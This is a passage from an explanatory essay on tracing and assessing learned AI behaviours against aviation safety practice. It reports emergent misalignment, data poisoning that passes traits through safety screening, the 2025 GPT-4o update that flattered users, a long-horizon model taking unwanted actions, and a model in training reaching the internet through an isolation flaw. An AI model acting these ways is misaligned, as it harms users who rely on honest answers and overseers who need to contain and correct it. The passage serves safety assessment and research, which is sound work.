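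*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed badly in most settings. Li, Zhao and colleagues blamed the method's approximations and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Their more basic objection was that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

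### Checking influence by retraining

The most convincing evidence for influence scores comes from a smaller problem. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which produced emergent misalignment. They then scored each example for its influence on the misaligned answers, removed a fifth of the examples and trained again.

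| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The scores pass the test for a data link here, since removing the examples they identify has a different effect from removing others. But the effect is modest. No small set of examples explains the misalignment, and training on only the least influential fifth still produced a misaligned model.

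Paulo and colleagues also compared the influence scores with WildGuard, a program that rates how harmful a text is. WildGuard separated good advice from bad in a mixed dataset almost perfectly, and more accurately than the influence scores did. But filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as effectively, so how bad an example looks is an imperfect guide to how much it contributes to misalignment.

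The most influential examples also differed between model families and sizes. Scores from one model helped filter data for another, but less well than the second model's own scores. A data link is therefore specific to one model, so the team would have to make a new one when it changed the network, even if the data stayed the same.

Removing the examples can also have side effects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internals, describes an experiment in which deleting some personal information from the training data made a model memorise more of what remained. Similarly, if the sign-classifier team deleted the images that led the network to rely on colour, the network might start to rely on some other shortcut.

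### Matching text

Some tools look for the words of an answer in the training text. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built at the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's open OLMo models. One of them learned from 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace works as follows:

1. Developers sort every possible starting point in the training text alphabetically, as in a vast index, so that a search doesn't have to read the whole text.
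2. From each word of the model's answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest passage that also occurs word for word in the training text.
3. It keeps the passages least likely to occur by chance, usually long ones with unusual words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in one trial, it would keep 23 before merging any that overlap.
4. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how closely they relate to the question and answer.

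OLMoTrace took 4.5 seconds on average to match a model's wording to its training data. When the model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace found the same wording there, and a user could open the web page it came from.

The match shows that the words were in the training data, but the model might have given the same answer without them, since thousands of other pages give the same fact in other words. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence that the answer is true. The absence of a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, for longer pieces of code, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first once someone had renamed the variables.

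When a model has learned a fact, researchers can test a tracing method against known sources. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark in which a model is fine-tuned on a collection of abstracts. Researchers select the questions that the model answers correctly only after fine-tuning, then check whether the method retrieves the abstracts that state those facts. This kind of benchmark isn't possible for most behaviours that matter to a safety assessor. Sycophancy or a reliance on colour isn't stated in any document, so there is no correct source to retrieve.

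### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a complete search of the training text can fail if the text has no visible connection with the behaviour. In *subliminal learning*, one model (the teacher) has a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and produces data unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers. A second model (the student) trains on the numbers and acquires the trait. Barez and colleagues report that a few "divergence tokens" carry the effect. These are the places where a teacher with a different trait would have written a different number. The effect also depends on the student's early layers.

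A reviewer who read every list would find only numbers. The original experiments worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, which suggested using different base models as an easy precaution. But according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, later work found a way to poison data that transfers a trait between different base models and survives filtering and complete paraphrasing.

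*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a similar result for AI agents, using models fine-tuned on synthetic records of agents using tools. Removing the harmful actions from the records did not remove the misalignment, which seemed to be spread through the data. When nobody had asked for harmful actions, the outcome depended on which model had written the records. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

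These results count heavily against tracing by content, but less against the record of origins that EASA wants. Even if a list of numbers looks harmless, a record could show which model wrote it. If developers later discovered a harmful trait in that model, they could find every data set it had contributed to. The record wouldn't help if nobody had noticed the trait, or if the numbers had come from an anonymous web page.

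Forecasting could catch some of what screening misses. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that predicts misalignment from the training data and helps a language model decide which examples to drop. On UltraChat, a set of conversations that already passes OpenAI's fine-tuning filter, the method often reduced the misalignment that training added.

### Into the model's internals

The next link connects a behaviour to the computation that produces it. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for *features*, patterns across many neurons that correspond to something recognisable.

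A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild the neuron values inside a model from a few items in a large dictionary. If $a$ is the list of values at one point in the model, $d_j$ the pattern for feature $j$ and $s_j$ its strength, training looks for a dictionary that makes

$$\Big\lVert a - \sum_j s_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |s_j|$$

small. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. To test whether it matters, they add or subtract the pattern $d_j$ while the model runs and observe how its answers change.

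An *attribution graph* connects such features for a single prompt. In a well-known example from 2025, Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas on the way to answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with California features, it answered "Sacramento". Researchers draw these graphs using a simplified copy of the model whose parts they can interpret. A graph could explain one bad answer in detail, but not establish how the model would answer other prompts.

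Wang and colleagues came closer to linking a whole behaviour, emergent misalignment, to a few features. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became stronger when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad data. Several corresponded to unpleasant characters. A "toxic persona" feature had the most control over the misalignment, and its strength also helped to predict whether a fine-tuned model would be misaligned. An assessor can understand a toxic persona, but not the rule about neuron 139,445 in CLIP.

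The link is still incomplete. Paulo and colleagues note that adjusting these features raised or lowered misalignment but did not eliminate it, so something else in the model must contribute. The dictionary also depends partly on how researchers trained it. Barez and colleagues list duplicated features, features that split into several, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. After retraining, a traceability record that cites feature 10 might no longer match any feature.

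*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) tries to explain why training produces the general behaviour. It identifies one internal direction for general misalignment and another for misbehaving only on the subject of the training data. The model could learn the narrow version if training penalised changes in its other behaviour. Without that penalty, it learned the general version, which had a lower training error and was less sensitive to small disturbances. However, Soligo (2025) had warned in earlier slides that the project's measures lacked a strong theoretical basis and had not been validated for prediction.

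Links to a model's internals can also lead back to its training data. A *persona vector* is a direction inside the model that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Barez and colleagues describe how developers can measure each training example against this vector before fine-tuning and flag the ones likely to strengthen the trait. This could link behaviours that no document states to the data, but somebody has to name the trait first. Most of the evidence that internal changes give early warning of new behaviour is also retrospective, since researchers usually knew what had emerged before they looked for its precursors.

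### Down to the tests

Links to tests are the easiest to make because they need no access to the weights or the training data. Aravantinos and Diehl's scheme drops low-level tests along with the low-level requirements, and replaces the high-level tests with a set of test images. No one can expect the network to pass every one. Stating a learned behaviour separately makes something like a low-level test possible again, such as the series of repainted signs.

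A test set can also link results to conditions. Gariel and colleagues recorded the distance to the other aircraft in each of their 379 test images, then calculated precision in four bands up to 1,500 metres. As they expected, the network did worse at longer range, which the overall precision of 79 per cent would not have shown on its own.

For a language model, the test is harder to define. Paulo and colleagues asked each model 44 questions ten times and had another model score the answers from 0 to 9. They counted answers scoring below 3 as misaligned. The resulting rate depends on the questions, the judge and the threshold, so all three belong in the record. The record should also include the exact format of the prompt, given the effect of the Python template, and separate rates for the kinds of misbehaviour that Domingues and colleagues distinguished.

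The test also needs enough answers to distinguish a real change from chance. If 45 per cent of 440 answers are misaligned, and the answers are independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{440}} \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 percentage points. For the difference between two such tests it is about 3.4 points, so a fall from 45 to 40 per cent could easily be a coincidence. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each filtering experiment, which would reduce the standard error to about 1 point if chance in the answers were the only source of variation. A team that kept a misalignment rate in its traceability records would need a similar effort to tell whether an update had changed it.

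### Whether a cause can replace a reason

If a learned behaviour has no parent requirement and developers can't say why they want it, they can't write a reason to take the parent requirement's place. They might instead offer links to data, internals and tests, reporting which images produced the behaviour, which feature inside the model carries it out and which tests detect it.

An assessor who learns why the angle-of-attack filter exists also learns what the aircraft would lose without it, so the cause of the filter was also a reason for having it. The model relies on colour only because this reduced the error on the training images, which would explain a reliance on sharp edges just as well.

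Soligo's result shows the difference between a cause and a reason. If general misalignment achieves a lower training error than narrow misalignment, that largely explains why models acquire it, but nobody would accept it as a reason to keep it. Better interpretability would not supply such a reason, because even a perfect account of how a model came to praise Nazis would not justify letting it do so.

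However, the cause of a behaviour can defeat a reason proposed for it. An engineer may justify the reliance on colour by pointing out that airport standards assign red to mandatory signs. If the data link then shows that the behaviour came entirely from simulator images of freshly painted signs, the assessor knows that training never tested that reason on worn signs. The engineer must find other evidence or change the classifier.

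Knowing a behaviour's cause also helps developers predict what a correction will do, so a link to the wrong part of the data could mislead them. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans explains that the broader misalignment practically disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason for wanting it. Both versions of the data contained insecure code, so developers who traced the misalignment to the code alone might have deleted it when they only needed to change the requests.

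## Review: what a safety assessment can decide

A safety assessor may know exactly what a model does and which data it learned this from, yet have no basis for accepting or rejecting the behaviour. That decision depends on the harm the behaviour could cause, which in turn depends on which people or machines act on the model's output.

### Severity on an aircraft

Paul and colleagues ranked the severity of failures in the system that keeps a landed aircraft on the runway's centreline. Their worksheet considers two ways each function could fail, by stopping or by producing a wrong result that nobody detects. For each failure, the assessors describe the effect on the aircraft, its crew and its occupants, and rate the severity in each phase of flight.

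A learned behaviour gets its severity through a chain of effects. Suppose the network misjudges the aircraft's position whenever the camera image is slightly tilted:

1. The network reports the wrong distance from the centreline.
2. If the networks for all three cameras make similar errors, the flight management system receives a misleading correction.
3. The flight management system steers the aircraft the wrong way.
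4. The aircraft can no longer land safely, which Paul and colleagues rate as catastrophic.

The safety assessment rates the severity of failures in the steering system and the camera equipment, but gives the network's own errors no separate rating. A wrong distance has an effect only when something acts on it, so the same error would presumably have no effect in cruise.

The assessors can act at any link in this chain. They might accept the behaviour if the camera's mounting can't tilt far enough to cause it. They might constrain the system by making it compare the three cameras' results, or reject the network until its developers have retrained it on tilted images. Paul and colleagues' derived requirement for altered images in the training data has a note beside it naming the hazard it reduces, so an engineer who later wants to drop those images can see what they were for.

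### A model with no fixed use

A language model that agrees too readily with its user does no harm if the user wants a second opinion on a cat's name, but it could be fatal if the user has decided to stop taking heart medicine or is an engineer checking the load on a balcony. The developer controls only the model's behaviour and usually doesn't know what users will do with its answers.

Suppliers of aircraft equipment have a small version of this problem when they don't know which aircraft their product will go into. The FAA advisory circular *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022) says that if a known fault could contribute to a serious failure condition in some installations but not in others, the supplier should put it in the highest class. This is workable for a radio, which can go into only a limited range of aircraft. For a general-purpose language model, the same rule would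 put almost every unwanted behaviour in the highest class, and the ranking would no longer help anyone decide what to fix first.

Ranking becomes possible again once somebody chooses a specific use. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise patients' records has procedures, staff who check the summaries, and a fairly definite list of things that could go wrong. It could rank excessive agreement much as an aircraft maker would, provided the developer had told it about the behaviour.

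A public chat service has no such list, but the company that runs it can study how people use it and rank behaviours against the riskiest common uses. It would have to keep updating that set of uses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* formally ranks models' capabilities. It has two thresholds, High and Critical, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this model, Astra, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and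 develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The thresholds work a little like assurance levels, because a model's rank determines the precautions. But they rank models by capability, which limits how much harm a model could do, and leave out behaviour, which affects how likely that harm is. Two models with equal hacking skill would get the same rank even if only one of them broke into systems without being asked. Excessive agreement takes no special capability, so it wouldn't reach either threshold however many people it hurt.

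Recent laws define some harms that assessors can rank others against. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk assessment to catastrophic risks as defined in California's disclosure law for frontier AI, and systemic risks as defined in the European Union's AI Act. A chatbot's flattery of its users would probably not be severe enough to meet either definition.

### An update that flattered its users

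In April 2025, OpenAI released a model with this fault. It began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, which many people used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

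The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of what the model remembered about each user, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early explanation, OpenAI said that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. One of its model designers, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, pointed to a system message with unintended effects. Both may have contributed.

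The evidence before release was mixed. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to every new model, said the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results and the users' reactions, and released the update.

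The A/B test was misleading. People often like being agreed with, so their approval was partly caused by the fault. A larger test would have measured that approval more precisely and made the case for release look stronger.

OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so this behaviour already had a parent requirement, but no release test checked for it. In an ordinary traceability review, aircraft software teams look for requirements that have no test. Such a review would have exposed the gap before anyone trained the update, and it would not have required any theory of learned behaviour.

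The derived-requirements procedure could also have helped. The new reward was a design choice, so somebody would have had to state its likely effects and send them to reviewers. It isn't hard to guess that rewarding users' approval partly means rewarding agreement with them.

The testers also could not block the release on their own. At the time, the tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. After the rollback, it committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results are good and the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned to let volunteers try some models before release, and promised to list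 known limitations even for small updates.

OpenAI wrote this account because the release had failed, and didn't report how often testers find a model slightly off when nothing is wrong, so outsiders can't tell how many good updates the new rule might delay. The testers' remark was also too vague to serve as a requirement. OpenAI could sensibly have held the update for a few days while someone found out what the testers meant by "off".

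### Staged reviews and safety cases

A later episode went differently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work by itself for long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in unwanted ways that no release test had covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what had happened, and improved training and monitoring. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity and then restored limited access.

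This is close to the aviation procedure. Staff found a behaviour, expressed it as tests and ranked what remained by severity, and the review could stop the model's use. But OpenAI did the ranking itself, and it gives examples of low severity without a scale that others could apply. It also notes that the model didn't necessarily attempt the same action in a replay, so a replay without incident is weak evidence that the problem has gone.

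OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's whole life into three stages. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The details below come from a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Use | Main protections | Evidence before the next stage |
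|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of the model's behaviour and of how easily people can monitor it, including replays of recorded programming work |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet and the company's code | Training for good behaviour, automatic filters, monitoring | More tests, a fresh look at monitoring alerts and, for the most capable models, outside testing |
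| External deployment | The public uses it | Training for good behaviour, automatic filters, later investigation of misuse | None, as this is the last stage |

OpenAI accepts that, at the research stage, training for good behaviour cannot yet prevent harm by itself, so it relies mainly on isolating the model. Reviewers at that stage therefore assess the isolation more than the model's behaviours. The sign-classifier team similarly used a second network instead of a list of derived requirements.

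If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release. It suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October 2026 after a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September through a flaw in its isolation. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected the access within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours.

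OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) relies on fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits for evidence about behaviour, and explains where each falls short. A reviewer has to combine this evidence into a judgement about safety. In other industries, engineers often do this with a *safety case*. Holloway and Graydon quote a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

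In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

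Under this definition, training seems a good place to start writing safety cases. A training run has a definite application and environment, with certain tasks, computers and network connections, so assessors can list the ways a model might get out and argue about each one. A public release has millions of applications, and it's unclear what "given" would mean for them. But the sycophantic update caused harm after release, where a safety case is hardest to write.

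### Independence from the developer

An aircraft maker needs a regulator's approval as well as its own safety assessment, whereas OpenAI makes its decisions internally. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The advisory group and the committee both have roles in the November 2026 process.

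In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would evaluate its work from inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise.

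Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access to OpenAI was very narrow. She said that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She argued that talking to staff matters because it shows assessors what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

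The sycophancy case supports Von Arx's point. An outside assessor who had read only the test results in April 2025 would have found little to object to. The useful evidence was the expert testers' unease, which the assessor would have learned about only by talking to them.

Safety assessors need authority as well as access to information. With MCAS, the regulator had the authority to refuse approval, but some of its key engineers lacked the information. OpenAI's assessors could end up with the information but not the authority. The company says their purpose is to give people a clearer view of how developers evaluate and manage risks. That may put pressure on the company, but its management still decides whether to release a model. Similarly, California's disclosure law helps outsiders check whether a developer followed its published procedure, but doesn't require anyone outside the company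 to approve a model.

### Keeping a fault labelled as a fault

A team can record a behaviour that it tolerates but doesn't want in an *open problem report*, and aviation authorities have set out what such a report should contain. The FAA circular covers equipment that could contribute to major or worse failure conditions, and the FAA has harmonised its technical content with EASA's counterpart, AMC 20-189. It asks for at least four classes:

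| Class | Meaning | Possible example from the sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure condition, or break operating rules | A faded holding-position sign triggers no braking |
| Functional | Affects a function, without such consequences | The display names an information sign a second late |
| Process | The developers departed from their process, with no possible effect on safety or function | A second reviewer didn't sign off a batch of labels that later proved correct |
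| Life cycle data | A flaw in a document or record | The list of training images has a wrong date |

The team must resolve a significant problem before approval unless it can show that the problem's effect on safety is acceptable. The team's summary for other parties must describe the problem in terms they can understand and state when it occurs, how the team has reduced its effects, and which other open reports are related. For significant and functional problems, the team must also determine the underlying technical cause.

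If OpenAI had needed such a report for the GPT-4o update, it might have read "agrees too readily with users, including on emotional subjects; cause unknown; no mitigation". A manager would have found that harder to overrule than a feeling that something was slightly off. The report would also have called for a correction, whereas a requirement describing the same behaviour would not have.

Somebody would have had to identify sycophancy before writing the problem report. A problem report also needs an expected behaviour to compare with the actual one. The Model Spec supplied one for sycophancy, but it doesn't do so where it permits several behaviours. If training has made a model favour efficiency over emotional support in such cases, there is no fault to report. Somebody still has to decide whether the preference is acceptable, and a derived requirement suits that decision better than a problem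 report does.

The FAA's other conditions would be hard to meet for a language model. Linking a behaviour to training data and internal features rarely establishes its technical cause with confidence. If another company controls a safeguard, the FAA also requires the supplier to confirm it with that company before counting it. A model developer that relied on its business customers to filter harmful answers would have to check with each of them. If it had published the weights for anyone to download, it might not know who they were.

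### When the model changes

A review applies to one set of weights, and retraining the same kind of network can produce a model that behaves differently. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of network repeatedly and changed only the random seed, a number that determines such things as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The resulting image classifiers had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy on pixelated images varied much more. Many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, and the seed helps determine which one the developers get.

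Changing the training data can have a similar but much larger effect. The developers of the runway network that Paul and colleagues used also trained versions that each used images from only one time of day. On overcast images, the morning and afternoon versions had similar mean squared errors, 2.9 and 3.3. On night images, the errors were 103 and 69. A reviewer who saw only the overcast results would have had little reason to think that replacing one version with the other mattered.

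Newer work on language models, including the fine-tuning experiments by Domingues, Dubiński and their colleagues, suggests the same. Both experiments show that a model's behaviour can change greatly while its headline score stays steady, though neither isolated the effect of the seed.

Reviews of separate changes don't add up to a review of the whole, either. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments independently, then combines them into one model and evaluates that for release. For the April update, the results for individual changes were encouraging and the combination was sycophantic. With ten possible adjustments there are

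$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

combinations. The developers only need to review the one they intend to release, but they have to review it as a new model.

The cost of doing so depends mostly on people. Suppose a developer keeps a record of 300 learned behaviours and tests each one with 440 answers, as Paulo and colleagues did for misalignment. Each update then requires 132,000 answers, which a computer can produce cheaply. Somebody has to interpret them, however. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of flagging a change when nothing has changed, even a perfectly harmless update will produce an average of

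$$300 \times 0.05 = 15$$

false alarms. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If an expert needs a day to investigate each alarm, that comes to 75 days a year spent on changes that didn't happen.

A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real changes. Suppose a harmful behaviour rises from 10 to 15 per cent of answers. With 440 answers before the update and 440 after, the 5 per cent threshold would catch the rise about 61 per cent of the time. A threshold of 0.1 per cent would produce a false alarm in only about one update in three, but would catch the rise only 15 per cent of the time. The developer could collect more answers, which is cheaper than paying more experts.

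These tests cover only behaviours already recorded. The developer also has to search again for new ones, as with the retrained sign classifier, and nobody can predict how long that will take.

A failed review can also make the test data less useful. Paul and colleagues argue that the data for the final check must stay separate from the development data, because developers who know the final test may produce a network that does well only on that test. If developers learn which images caused a failure, they can train on similar ones, and the original images become a poorer check on the new network. Tests based on real incidents have the same problem. OpenAI found that improving a model's results on such tests made it safer in use, so developers have a good reason to train against them, but the next reviewer will need tests that the developers haven't seen.
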